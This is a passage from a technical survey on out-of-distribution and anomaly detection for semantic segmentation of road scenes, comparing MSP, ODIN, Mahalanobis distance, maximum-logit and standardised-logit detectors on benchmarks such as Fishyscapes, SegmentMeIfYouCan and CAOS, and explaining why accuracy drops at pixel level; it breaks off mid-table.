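2. **Fix what can be fixed.** For ODIN, set $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0$. For the Mahalanobis detector, use the last hidden layer with normalised features and no layer weights. For OE, write down the auxiliary set and $\lambda$ before training. These versions may be slightly worse than tuned ones, but someone could actually deploy them.

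3. **Tune on different outliers, if at all.** The tuning outliers should share no classes with the test outliers and preferably come from another source. One option is to tune on all the outlier sets except one, test on that one, and rotate. Give every detector the same tuning images and a similar number of attempts. Report the untuned version beside the tuned one.

4. **Use near and far sets, and restyled ID images.** The sets in the OpenOOD table are a sensible default. Add corrupted or restyled images of known classes, and count it as an error when the detector flags one that the classifier gets right. Otherwise a detector of unusual styles can pass for a detector of new classes.

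5. **Vary the network.** Test at least one convolutional network and one pretrained transformer, with several training runs of any network trained from scratch. All the detectors that don't retrain should use the same weights.

6. **Include cheap baselines.** The MSP, maximum logit and energy score all come from the same forward pass. A more expensive method should beat the best of them.

7. **Report each outlier set separately.** SSB-hard has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879, so pooling them would mostly measure SSB-hard. Give the AUROC and the FPR95, state which class is positive, and add the classifier's accuracy, the number of passes per image and any outlier data used.

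8. **Work out the false alarms at a realistic outlier rate.** Suppose a detector accepts 95% of ID images and catches 90% of outliers, and one image in a hundred is an outlier. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 90 outliers and 495 ID images, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

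## Applying the detectors to every pixel, and what the tests found

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In a photograph of a street, a segmentation network labels each pixel as road, pavement, car or another class. Most tests of OOD detection on this task use networks trained on Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training images of street scenes in European cities, labelled with 19 classes.

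If a crate has fallen onto the road, nearly all the pixels in the image still show something familiar, and perhaps a few hundred show the crate. The network has to give those pixels one of its 19 classes too. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* by Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) shows an example in which a network labelled two storage crates almost entirely as road. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* by Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) shows another in which a network confidently labelled a tiger as a person.

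A car has to locate the crate, so a single result for the whole image would be little help here. Anomaly segmentation marks the pixels that belong to objects outside the training classes. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) defines an anomaly strictly by class, so a car in an unusual colour doesn't count as one. It also defines a second task, obstacle segmentation, which covers any object on the road whether or not its class is known, so there is no need to decide whether a rickshaw is a kind of car.

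### One score for every pixel

A segmentation network computes a full set of logits at every pixel. Writing $z_{i,c}(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ at pixel $i$, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) becomes

$$S_i(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{z_{i,c}(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_{i,j}(x)}}$$

Papers on anomaly segmentation usually report $1 - S_i(x)$, so that a high score means an anomaly. One forward pass scores every pixel.

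ODIN's temperature carries over just as easily, since it only divides the logits at each pixel by $T$. The input step is harder to adapt. An image classifier has one log-score to differentiate, but a Cityscapes image of 1024 by 2048 pixels has about 2.1 million. Angus and colleagues write the step with the sum of all of them:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_i \log S_i(x;T)\Big)$$

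This needs only one backward pass, but it shifts each colour value in the direction that raises the scores of the whole neighbourhood that value influences. The colour of a pixel at the edge of a crate may therefore shift in a direction that makes the surrounding road look more familiar.

The formula in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* instead uses the gradient of each pixel's own score with respect to that pixel. Computing this literally would require millions of backward passes per image. The reported running time of 16.7 seconds is too short for that, so the code presumably uses a sum or some other shortcut.

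Some tests of ODIN on segmentation leave out the input step. Angus and colleagues dropped it because choosing $\varepsilon$ would require outlier images, although they did tune the temperature on outlier images. Their ODIN is therefore an MSP with a tuned temperature. Blum and colleagues left ODIN out of their results. In early experiments, they found that temperature scaling improved the MSP only a little and that the input step didn't fit in GPU memory with their large network.

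For the Mahalanobis detector, each position in the last hidden layer has its own feature vector $h_i(x)$, and the training labels, shrunk to the size of that layer, provide a class for each position. Chan and colleagues compute

$$d_{i,c}^2(x) = \big(h_i(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma_c^{-1}\big(h_i(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

and use the smallest distance over the classes as the anomaly score. Each class has its own covariance here, whereas the original detector shares one between all classes. A shortage of examples is less of a problem than with images, because a few thousand street scenes contain a very large number of pixels.

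Separate covariances do weaken the link between the distance and the Gaussian density. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, write the negative log-density of a Gaussian as

$$\tfrac12 d^2 + \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma + \text{constant}$$

When each class has its own covariance, the middle term differs between classes, but the score leaves it out. Many unfamiliar pixels then have a small distance to a class whose features spread widely, because the score doesn't penalize that spread.

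### The memory that Mahalanobis distance needs

Angus and colleagues gave each class a separate mean at each position, so that road at the bottom of the image has a different mean from road near the horizon. Each class had a single covariance, shared across all positions. This combination worked better in their initial tests than the alternatives they tried.

It also takes a lot of memory. If the feature map has an eighth of the image's height and width, it has 128 by 256 positions. With 19 classes and 512 features, the means alone are about 319 million numbers, or 1.3 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Subtracting them from an image's features all at once takes another 1.3 gigabytes, in addition to the memory the network uses.

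Angus and colleagues therefore added a layer that reduces the 512 features to 32 before measuring distances, which cuts the means in this example to 80 megabytes. They tried it only on PSPNet, the smaller of their two networks. On the larger one, DeepLabV3+, the Mahalanobis detector didn't fit on their hardware.

The extra layer barely affected segmentation. PSPNet's mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual measure, was 67.2% on Cityscapes without the layer and 67.0% with it. To compute mIoU, the number of pixels assigned to a class in both the prediction and the correct labels is divided by the number assigned to it in either, and the results are averaged over classes.

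Detection could still suffer because the layer learns to keep whatever helps classify pixels, and may discard information that helps only detection. On whole CIFAR-10 images, feature directions that were almost useless for classification were enough to detect house numbers. The full method may therefore perform better than a result for 32 features suggests.

### Rare pixels and low precision

These tests treat anomalous pixels as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. The other main measure is average precision. Chan and colleagues report it as the area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC), which is nearly identical.

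High precision is hard to achieve when anomalies are small. In RoadObstacle21, one of the two test sets in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, obstacles cover 0.12% of the image area and the rest of the evaluated road covers 39.08%. The evaluation ignores everything outside the road, which leaves more than 300 ordinary road pixels for every obstacle pixel.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 114 obstacle pixels but also flags 1,954 road pixels, so its precision is

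$$\frac{114}{114+1954} = 5.5\%$$

About 17 of every 18 flagged pixels are false alarms. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.3% for half of the flagged pixels to be correct at the same recall.

In RoadAnomaly21, the other test set, 13.83% of pixels are anomalous and 82.17% are ordinary, so the same detector would have a precision of 76%.

AUROC does not reflect this difference, since a detector with 95% recall at a 5% false positive rate has an AUROC of at least 90% on either dataset. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* and *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) both reject AUROC for anomaly segmentation because of the imbalance, although earlier papers on the task used it.

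### Counting objects

Pixel-level measures weight large objects most heavily. The anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, so missing the smallest one would have almost no effect on a pixel-level score. Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions, which they call components.

For a true component $k$, let $\hat K(k)$ be all the predicted components that touch it, and let $A(k)$ be the pixels of the other true components. The overlap measure is

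$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat K(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat K(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

The component counts as found if this exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A predicted component counts as a false positive if the fraction of its pixels that are truly anomalous is $\tau$ or less. The score that combines these counts is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FN}+\text{FP}}$$

where TP is the number of true components found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false positives. Chan and colleagues average $F_1$ over eleven values of $\tau$ from 0.25 to 0.75.

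Suppose an image shows a road with a crate covering 1,000 pixels and a ball covering 100. A detector marks 900 pixels of the crate and 100 pixels of road beside it, misses the ball, and also marks a 300-pixel shadow. Its pixel-level recall is 82% and its precision is 69%. At component level, the crate counts as found at every threshold because its sIoU is 900/1,100, or 82%. The component-level $F_1$ is lower, at 50%, because the ball is a miss and the shadow is a false positive.

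Removing $A(k)$ from the denominator raises the score when one predicted region covers two neighbouring obstacles. If each obstacle has 100 pixels and the prediction covers both of them plus two pixels between them, the ordinary intersection over union is 100/202 for each, or just under 50%. The adjusted version is 100/102, or 98%. The higher score is reasonable for driving, since the car has to avoid the region whether it contains one object or two.

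The benchmark's default method turns pixel scores into regions using the threshold with the best pixel-level $F_1$ on the test labels, which a deployed system wouldn't have. It then deletes predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track and 50 on the obstacle track. Without this step, the MSP's false positives on RoadObstacle21 at $\tau=0.5$ rise from 1,503 to 9,624, and its average $F_1$ falls from 6.9% to 1.4%.

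### Auto-rickshaws and indoor scenes

Angus and colleagues tested whether the best detectors for images are also the best for pixels. They trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes and compared seven scores: the MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, a confidence value from an extra output branch, the sum of variances, and mutual information. The last two measure how much the predictions vary when the network is run several times with random units switched off.

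Their test sets came from two existing segmentation datasets:

- SUN has 908 kinds of scene, from streets to conference rooms, and 3,819 labels. Angus and colleagues kept the labels that match a Cityscapes class as ID, ignored ambiguous ones such as "wall", and treated the rest as OOD. They discarded small images and resized the others to the dimensions of Cityscapes.
- The India Driving Dataset, IDD, has the same classes as Cityscapes plus the auto-rickshaw. Indian streets look different enough that even the familiar classes tended to get higher OOD scores. Angus and colleagues therefore evaluated only cars, as ID, and auto-rickshaws, as OOD.

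They mixed both sets with Cityscapes evaluation images, which gave about three ID pixels for each OOD pixel with SUN and 7.5 with IDD. OOD pixels are therefore far more common in these tests than obstacle pixels are in RoadObstacle21. They also tested images made entirely of noise. Independent random noise was usually easy to detect, but Perlin noise, which forms large smooth blobs of colour, was much harder.

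On SUN with PSPNet, the ranking matched the one for whole images: Mahalanobis distance was best, followed by ODIN and then the MSP. On IDD, ODIN was best of the three and Mahalanobis distance was worst. With DeepLabV3+ on IDD, mutual information was best on three of the four measures and ODIN was second, although mutual information was one of the worst scores with PSPNet. The confidence branch, which beats the MSP on whole images, did worse than the MSP with PSPNet. A good result on CIFAR images is therefore weak evidence about which score to choose for a segmentation network.

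Every method also performed much worse than in its original paper. The image-level papers had reported values of about 0.95 and above on the same kinds of measure, and the pixel-level results were far lower. (Angus and colleagues present them as bar charts, without exact figures.)

Differences in the outliers tested complicate this comparison. The high image-level figures came mostly from far outliers, but an auto-rickshaw is a near outlier for a network trained to recognize cars, and ODIN had trouble with near outliers even on whole images. Nearness is a weaker explanation for the drop on SUN, since many of its objects look nothing like a Cityscapes class.

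The evaluation may also have disadvantaged high temperatures. To save memory, Angus and colleagues approximated their measures with 400 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1. With 19 classes and $T=1000$, any pixel whose top logit exceeds the others by up to about 40 on average has a score between 0.0526 and 0.0551. That range fits within one step of the grid, so the thresholds can't separate those pixels. The paper describes rescaling the Mahalanobis distances but not ODIN's scores, so the tuning may have favoured a lower temperature than ODIN would otherwise use.

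In the score maps, every method wrongly highlighted the boundaries between known classes, such as the outline of a car against the road, much as it highlighted unknown objects. Angus and colleagues tried to remove these outlines with standard image filters that shrink and expand marked regions, but this improved performance by only about 0.001 on measures that run from 0 to 1.

Missed anomalies may be more dangerous than the more visible problem of false alarms at boundaries. PSPNet labelled a flooded road as road, and the entropy score there was low. Both networks mistook an auto-rickshaw for a car and gave it an entropy similar to that of real cars nearby. Filtering the score map can't recover an object that the score doesn't highlight.

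### Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues built Fishyscapes, a public benchmark with three parts. Fishyscapes Static adds cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects from a general photograph collection to Cityscapes scenes. It has 30 public validation images and 1,000 hidden test images, some with artificial fog. Fishyscapes Web uses new objects from the internet and was designed to change every three months, so that nobody could tune a detector to a fixed set of anomalies. The Web images are withheld completely, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023).

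Fishyscapes Lost & Found contains real photographs of small objects on roads, taken with the same setup as Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues built it from the older Lost and Found dataset, removing scenes where the hazard was a child or a bicycle because those are Cityscapes training classes. They also labelled the background. The original labels covered only the objects and the road, which a detector can separate more easily than an object and a complicated building.

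The table gives some of their results, as average precision and FPR95. All the methods use versions of DeepLabV3+.

| Method | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 | Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.5% / 95.0% | 2.6% / 95.0% | 2.8% / 95.0% | 0.3% / 95.0% |
| MSP | 12.9% / 39.8% | 17.7% / 33.6% | 17.8% / 38.1% | 1.8% / 44.8% |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4% / 39.8% | 23.6% / 33.4% | 23.8% / 37.8% | 2.9% / 44.8% |
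| Extra class for unlabelled objects | 45.0% / 19.4% | 52.9% / 13.3% | 56.8% / 14.7% | 10.3% / 22.1% |
| Learned feature density, lowest over layers | 62.1% / 17.4% | 78.9% / 9.3% | 41.9% / 47.1% | 4.3% / 47.2% |

The MSP's average precision on real photographs was 1.8%, which is six times better than chance but useless for deciding when to brake. At the threshold where it catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, it also flags nearly half of the ordinary ones (its FPR95).

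Softmax entropy had higher average precision than the MSP in every column, with no extra computation. It uses the probabilities of all the classes rather than only the largest, so it is the better baseline here.

The last row shows how misleading pasted objects can be. Its method fits a density model to the features of Cityscapes pixels, as the Mahalanobis detector does, but uses a neural network instead of a Gaussian. Between March and June, Blum and colleagues blended the web objects better by adding blur and glow effects and changing the colour processing. The method's average precision fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The objects also changed, but scores in the other rows rose slightly, so the method had probably been detecting signs of image editing. On real photographs, its average precision was only 4.3%.

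Fishyscapes reports no results for Mahalanobis distance, but it provides some evidence that ODIN's input step can work on segmentation with a score other than the softmax. When Blum and colleagues applied the step to one version of the density model, its average precision on the Static test set rose from 52.5% to 55.4%.

Later methods score much higher than the early detectors did in 2019. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 95.3% on Static and 93.1% on Lost & Found in its own tests.

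### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Chan and colleagues thought existing benchmarks had too few kinds of anomaly and relied too heavily on synthetic images. Their two test sets contain only real photographs, and the labels are private.

RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web images, each of a different scene, with 262 anomalous components of 26 types. Many are animals, and others are vehicles that Cityscapes doesn't include, such as jet skis and carriages. The anomalies can appear anywhere in the image. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images from Switzerland and Germany, covering several road surfaces and weather conditions. Its 388 obstacles are always on the road and belong to 31 types, including stuffed toys and tree stumps.

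The benchmark is the best direct comparison of the early approaches, MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, because all three use the same DeepLabV3+ network. The fourth method in the table, entropy-maximising training, fine-tunes this network to give uncertain predictions for objects from another image collection, much as outlier exposure does with a classifier. It comes from *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020).

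| Method | RoadAnomaly21 AuPRC | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AuPRC | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | about 14% | 95% | about 0.3% | 95% | – |
| MSP | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% | 1.17 |
| ODIN | 33.1% | 71.7% | 21.2% | 15.4% | 16.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0% | 87.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% | 63.60 |
| Entropy-maximising training | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% | 1.07 |

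(The random scores are calculated from the share of anomalous pixels.)

On RoadAnomaly21, the Mahalanobis detector is barely better than chance. To catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, it has to flag 87% of the ordinary ones. ODIN's AuPRC is five points higher than the MSP's, but its FPR95 is almost the same.

The MSP does better relative to chance on RoadObstacle21 than on RoadAnomaly21, even though its AuPRC is lower (15.7% against 28.0%). It scores about 50 times the random level on RoadObstacle21 and only twice the random level on RoadAnomaly21, and its FPR95 is far lower on RoadObstacle21. Because the random level differs between datasets, AuPRC should only be compared between detectors on the same dataset.

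Entropy-maximising training does much better than the others on both tracks, and the network's mIoU on Cityscapes fell only from 90.3% to 89.3%. It also runs as fast as the MSP, because the extra work happens in training. ODIN takes 14 times as long as the MSP, and the Mahalanobis detector 54 times as long. Neither would be fast enough for a moving car with this implementation and graphics card, even if they were accurate.

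The early methods score even worse when objects are counted. The table shows how many true components each method found at $\tau=0.5$ and how many false ones it predicted.

| Method | Anomalies found, of 262 | False regions | Obstacles found, of 388 | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 29 | 714 | 62 | 1,503 |
| ODIN | 36 | 985 | 76 | 1,079 |
| Mahalanobis | 21 | 1,478 | 36 | 1,104 |
| Entropy-maximising training | 147 | 421 | 211 | 158 |

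ODIN found the most objects of the three early methods, but only about one anomaly in seven and one obstacle in five. On RoadObstacle21 it predicted 14 false regions for every obstacle it found. Entropy-maximising training led in AuPRC but still missed nearly half of the objects on each track.

Some methods designed to measure a network's uncertainty also did badly on obstacles, scoring below the MSP. An ensemble of networks had an AuPRC of 1.1%, and a learned feature density, the type of method that had led on Fishyscapes Static, had 0.8%. Both used different networks from the MSP, which makes the comparison with it less reliable.

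Chan and colleagues also split the anomalies by type. Entropy-maximising training had an average component $F_1$ of 41.9% on images with only animals and 16.2% on images with only vehicles. This fits the usual difficulty with near outliers, since unfamiliar vehicles have wheels and windows like familiar ones. MSP and ODIN scored around 5% on both groups, too low for the type of object to make a visible difference.

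### ODIN and Mahalanobis distance against the MSP

Chan and colleagues conclude that the methods from image classification "do not generalize well" to segmentation. This is true of their accuracy in absolute terms. Whether ODIN and Mahalanobis distance still improve on the MSP is a separate question, and the answer is that they often do. The same benchmark includes three older datasets, again with AuPRC and FPR95:

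| Dataset | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Entropy-maximising training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation images | 5.6% / 40.5% | 15.5% / 38.4% | 32.9% / 8.7% | 44.3% / 37.7% |
| Lost and Found, known classes removed | 30.1% / 33.2% | 51.0% / 30.7% | 55.0% / 12.9% | 77.9% / 9.7% |
| Small Obstacle, from India | 0.7% / 57.1% | 1.7% / 51.7% | 1.4% / 45.5% | 4.9% / 63.1% |

ODIN beat the MSP on both measures on all five datasets, including the two new test sets. The Mahalanobis detector did so on all but RoadAnomaly21. On the Fishyscapes images, its AuPRC was nearly six times the MSP's, and at 95% recall it flagged far fewer ordinary pixels than even entropy-maximising training did. The two Lost and Found sets share a camera setup and country with part of Cityscapes, so their backgrounds are unusually familiar.

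The results on SUN agree, since ODIN and Mahalanobis distance both beat the MSP there. ODIN's first place on IDD with PSPNet also agrees, although ODIN's temperature had been tuned on outliers.

Some results also count against each method. ODIN's advantage in FPR95 was small, between 0.3 and 5.4 percentage points on the five datasets, and Blum and colleagues saw little benefit from its temperature. The Mahalanobis detector did worse than the MSP on IDD and RoadAnomaly21. On RoadObstacle21 it had a better AuPRC than the MSP but found only 36 obstacles, while the MSP found 62, so ranking pixels better didn't help it outline objects.

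Even the detectors that won these comparisons were not accurate enough to use. On Small Obstacle, ODIN's AuPRC was only 1.7%, though that was more than double the MSP's. Every method did poorly on this dataset, whose images are often dark or blurred because it was designed for use with a laser scanner as well as a camera.

The size of the absolute drop also depends on the measure. On RoadObstacle21, the MSP's FPR95 is 16.6%, lower than the 34.9% average that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 images, with outliers as the positive class in both cases. But 16.6% still means a false alarm on about one road pixel in six, which is too many for practical use. This problem shows up in precision and component scores but not in FPR95 alone.

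### The same detectors on different road surfaces

Chan and colleagues also report separate results for the seven kinds of road scene that make up RoadObstacle21. These are AuPRC figures:

| Scene | Images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Entropy-maximising training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked road with snow beside it | 40 | 11.7% | 14.9% | 25.9% | 77.1% |
| Dark asphalt with leaves | 47 | 69.3% | 74.8% | 46.7% | 96.9% |
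| Gravel | 33 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| Grey asphalt | 66 | 43.4% | 73.8% | 84.7% | 94.8% |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8% | 9.9% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Sun reflecting off wet road | 72 | 2.1% | 2.8% | 13.9% | 43.2% |
| Bricks | 39 | 32.7% | 48.8% | 83.6% | 93.9% |

The results vary widely within each column. With the same network and settings, ODIN works fairly well on dark asphalt but is close to useless on a wet road in sunlight. Testing it on only one kind of road could therefore lead to almost any conclusion, depending on the road chosen.

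The Mahalanobis detector beats the MSP on six of the seven surfaces. It also beats ODIN on six, by more than 50 points on the motorway, but on the full dataset its AuPRC is 20.9%, slightly below ODIN's 21.2%. The average AuPRC over the seven surfaces, weighted by number of images, is 52% for Mahalanobis distance, 41% for ODIN and 29% for the MSP, so all three detectors score much lower when the images are pooled.

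Pooling the images forces a detector to use one threshold for every surface. If ordinary gravel gets larger distances than a crate on grey asphalt, no single threshold can accept the gravel and flag the crate, even when the crate stands out clearly from its own road. That is probably why Mahalanobis distance loses the most. Entropy-maximising training is less affected. Its AuPRC averages 79% over the surfaces and is higher on the pooled images, at 85.1%.

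## Why the detectors lose accuracy on pixels

Detectors lose accuracy on pixels partly because each class has its own normal range of scores, so no single threshold suits them all. In the best ablation on the subject, this mattered more than the cause usually given, which is that segmentation networks are unsure about many ordinary pixels, especially at the edges of objects. Edges do cause false alarms, and Chan and colleagues give the high uncertainty there as an example of why image-level methods don't generalise well. Most of the other proposed causes are plausible but untested.

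### Low confidence on familiar pixels

Some loss of confidence at class boundaries is unavoidable. PSPNet and DeepLabV3+ compute their logits on a coarse grid, then enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation just before the softmax. Suppose one grid cell shows a car, with logits of 10 for "car" and 0 for "road", and the next cell shows road, with the logits reversed. Halfway between them both logits are 5, so the MSP is at most 50%. Because interpolated logits change continuously, a tie like this occurs wherever the predicted class changes.

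The detectors lose the most accuracy on small and distant objects because a larger share of these objects' pixels lies near the edge. A two-pixel band just inside the outline covers 4% of a square object 200 pixels wide, but 36% of one 20 pixels wide.

*Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues, 2018) describes sources of doubt other than edges, such as underexposed parts of a scene and labels that are ambiguous even for people, like fence against wall, or road against a low pavement. Annotators sometimes label a small transport vehicle as a car and sometimes as a truck. This doubt comes from the data and is called aleatoric uncertainty. A detector needs to find epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training examples, but the MSP mixes the two. In the paper's score maps, the MSP responded mainly to borders,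 small objects and distant parts of the scene, which occur in most training images.

Their results on WildDash, a set of deliberately difficult road scenes, show how much this can matter. In 15 of its 156 test images, which include noise and indoor scenes, every pixel counts as an outlier. With a network trained on Cityscapes, the MSP had an average precision of 11.9%. Random scores would get about 9.6%, so the network's confidence was almost as low on difficult streets as on the outliers. Adding WildDash's 70 validation images to the training set gave the network more examples of difficult streets and raised the MSP's average precision to 19.3%. This supports the explanation, although the extra training could also have changed the network's response to the outliers.

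Angus and colleagues suggest that shadows, occlusion and distance disrupt individual pixels without affecting the classification of a whole image. Their evidence is one Cityscapes scene, in which entropy is high at the far end of the road and in the shade of a building. They didn't compare shaded pixels with similar unshaded ones, so this part of the explanation is a conjecture.

### Probability shared among similar classes

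Similar classes can lower a model's confidence across a whole object, not just at its edge. If two classes tie for the top logit, the MSP can't exceed a half, and if three tie it can't exceed a third, however familiar the object is. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) reports this problem in classifiers with hundreds of classes and proposes using the maximum logit instead.

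Suppose a network with 19 classes gives a pixel on a fence a logit of 10 for "fence", 9.9 for "wall" and 0 for every other class. It gives a pixel on an unknown object a logit of 5 for the top class and 0 for the rest.

| Pixel | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 52% | 10 |
| Unknown object | 89% | 5 |

The MSP wrongly ranks the fence as the more anomalous of the two. The maximum logit ranks them correctly because a high logit for "wall" doesn't reduce the logit for "fence".

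The results on whole images fit this explanation. The maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, but only from 90.1% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the idea by averaging the softmax probabilities over held-out images for each predicted class, then scoring new images by their Kullback-Leibler divergence from the closest average. An image whose probability is split between two dog breeds isn't unusual under this score if images of those breeds often have the same split. The score uses only the probabilities and ignores the overall level of the logits, but its AUROC on Places365 was again 85.8%, so the way probability is spread across classes contains information that the MSP discards.

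For pixels, Hendrycks and colleagues built the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark, which has two parts:

- StreetHazards comes from a driving simulator. Its 1,500 test images contain 250 different foreign objects, from kangaroos to grandfather clocks. The simulator renders each object with the scene's own lighting, which avoids the telltale edges of pasted objects.
- BDD-Anomaly contains real driving photographs. Motorcycles, bicycles and trains serve as the anomalies, and the training set leaves out every image that shows one.

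They compared the two scores on a PSPNet:

| Dataset | Measure | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | AUPR | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| StreetHazards | FPR95 | 33.7% | 26.5% |
| BDD-Anomaly | AUPR | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| BDD-Anomaly | FPR95 | 24.5% | 14.0% |

The maximum logit is clearly better, but similar classes sharing probability may not be the main reason. StreetHazards has only 12 training classes, including road, pole and pedestrian, and few of them look alike. If similar classes were the only problem, the improvement should be nearly as small as on CIFAR-10.

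Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that the maximum logit also gives fewer false alarms at boundaries, and they suggest that one class may "hand off" to the next. Suppose the logit for "car" falls from 10 to 8 across a boundary while the logit for "road" rises from 8 to 10. Halfway across, both are 9, so the MSP drops to 50% but the maximum logit drops only from 10 to 9. The hand-off depends on both classes having high logits near the boundary. In the earlier example, where the losing logit was 0, the maximum logit falls by half. They offer the hand-off only as a potential explanation and didn't measure how often it happens.

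To save memory, they also calculated each measure separately for every image and averaged the results. The threshold for FPR95 could therefore differ from image to image, whereas a deployed detector normally uses one threshold for all images.

### A different range of logits for each class

A single threshold works poorly for the maximum logit because the logit's normal value depends on the predicted class. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that an unknown object labelled as road can have a higher maximum logit than a real train labelled correctly. Any threshold high enough to flag the object also flags the train.

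Their correction needs no retraining. They run the network on its training images, group the pixels by predicted class, and record the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the maximum logit in each group. The standardised score of pixel $i$, with predicted class $\hat y_i$, is

$$\text{SML}_i(x) = \frac{\max_c z_{i,c}(x) - \mu_{\hat y_i}}{\sigma_{\hat y_i}}$$

Suppose the maximum logit has a mean of 16 for pixels labelled as road and 8 for pixels labelled as train, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. A crate labelled as road with a maximum logit of 10 has a standardised score of −3, while an ordinary train pixel with a maximum logit of 8 scores 0. The crate's higher raw logit would wrongly rank it as less anomalous than the train pixel, and standardising corrects the order.

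Jung and colleagues then mark a band around every border between predicted classes and replace the scores at the band's outer edge with the average score of neighbouring pixels outside it. They narrow the band and repeat, four times in all, so that scores from the interiors of objects spread towards the border. Finally, they smooth the result by averaging each pixel's score with those of widely spaced pixels around it.

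The table shows what each step adds on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images:

| Score | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| Maximum logit | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Standardised maximum logit | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Standardised, with boundary suppression | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| Standardised, with smoothing | 36.0% | 15.7% |
| Standardised, with both | 36.6% | 14.5% |

Standardising the maximum logit accounts for nearly all of the fall in FPR95 from 38.1%. Boundary suppression lowers it by less than one further percentage point, though it raises average precision by four points. On this dataset, differences between classes therefore reduce accuracy more than false alarms at boundaries do.

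The benefit of cleaning up boundaries also depends on the score. When Jung and colleagues applied boundary suppression and smoothing to the MSP, FPR95 rose by 3.2 points and average precision improved by only 1.1. On the raw maximum logit, both measures got worse. They point out that averaging neighbouring logits makes little sense when the same value is normal for one class and suspicious for another. This may explain why Angus and colleagues, who used unstandardised scores, gained almost nothing from filtering out boundaries. However, the two experiments used different filters and networks, so they aren't directly comparable.

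Jung and colleagues also measured how much the false alarms harm ordinary segmentation. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels in Lost & Found, then ran the detectors on Cityscapes and counted every flagged pixel as a segmentation error. The network's mean intersection over union fell from 80.3% to 19.2% with the MSP, 26.2% with the maximum logit and 68.7% with the full standardised method. That method's extra steps added about 15 milliseconds in total to the network's 61 milliseconds per image.

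The full method kept its advantage on every other network tested. With a smaller ResNet-50, FPR95 was 45.0% for the MSP, 49.0% for the maximum logit and 19.6% for the full method. The maximum logit did worse than the MSP on this measure, so it isn't a reliable fix on its own.

Standardisation helps less when the anomalies and backgrounds are more varied. On Road Anomaly, a set of 60 web photographs, the full method lowered FPR95 from the MSP's 68.4% to 49.7% and raised average precision from 20.6% to 25.8%. Standardisation also corrects only for differences between classes. Gravel and asphalt both belong to "road", so they share a mean and a standard deviation even if their normal logits differ.

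### One perturbation for millions of scores

ODIN's input step has its own problem on segmentation networks because each colour value affects the scores of many pixels, and a change that raises one pixel's score may lower another's.

Write $a_{ik}$ for the rate at which the log-score of pixel $i$, $\log S_i(x;T)$, rises with colour value $k$. If the step uses the sum of all the log-scores, as in Angus and colleagues' formula, colour value $k$ moves by

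$$\delta_k = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i a_{ik}\Big)$$

To first order, the log-score of pixel $j$ then changes by

$$\sum_k a_{jk}\,\delta_k = \varepsilon \sum_k a_{jk}\,\text{sign}\Big(\sum_i a_{ik}\Big)$$

A step computed for pixel $j$ alone would raise its log-score by $\varepsilon\sum_k |a_{jk}|$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the 1-norm of its gradient. ODIN relies on this norm being larger for familiar inputs. With a shared step, each colour value $k$ for which $a_{jk}$ and its sum over all pixels have opposite signs lowers pixel $j$'s log-score.

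Take one road pixel, one crate pixel and two colour values that affect both:

| Pixel | Gradient, value 1 | Gradient, value 2 | Change with its own step | Change with a shared step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
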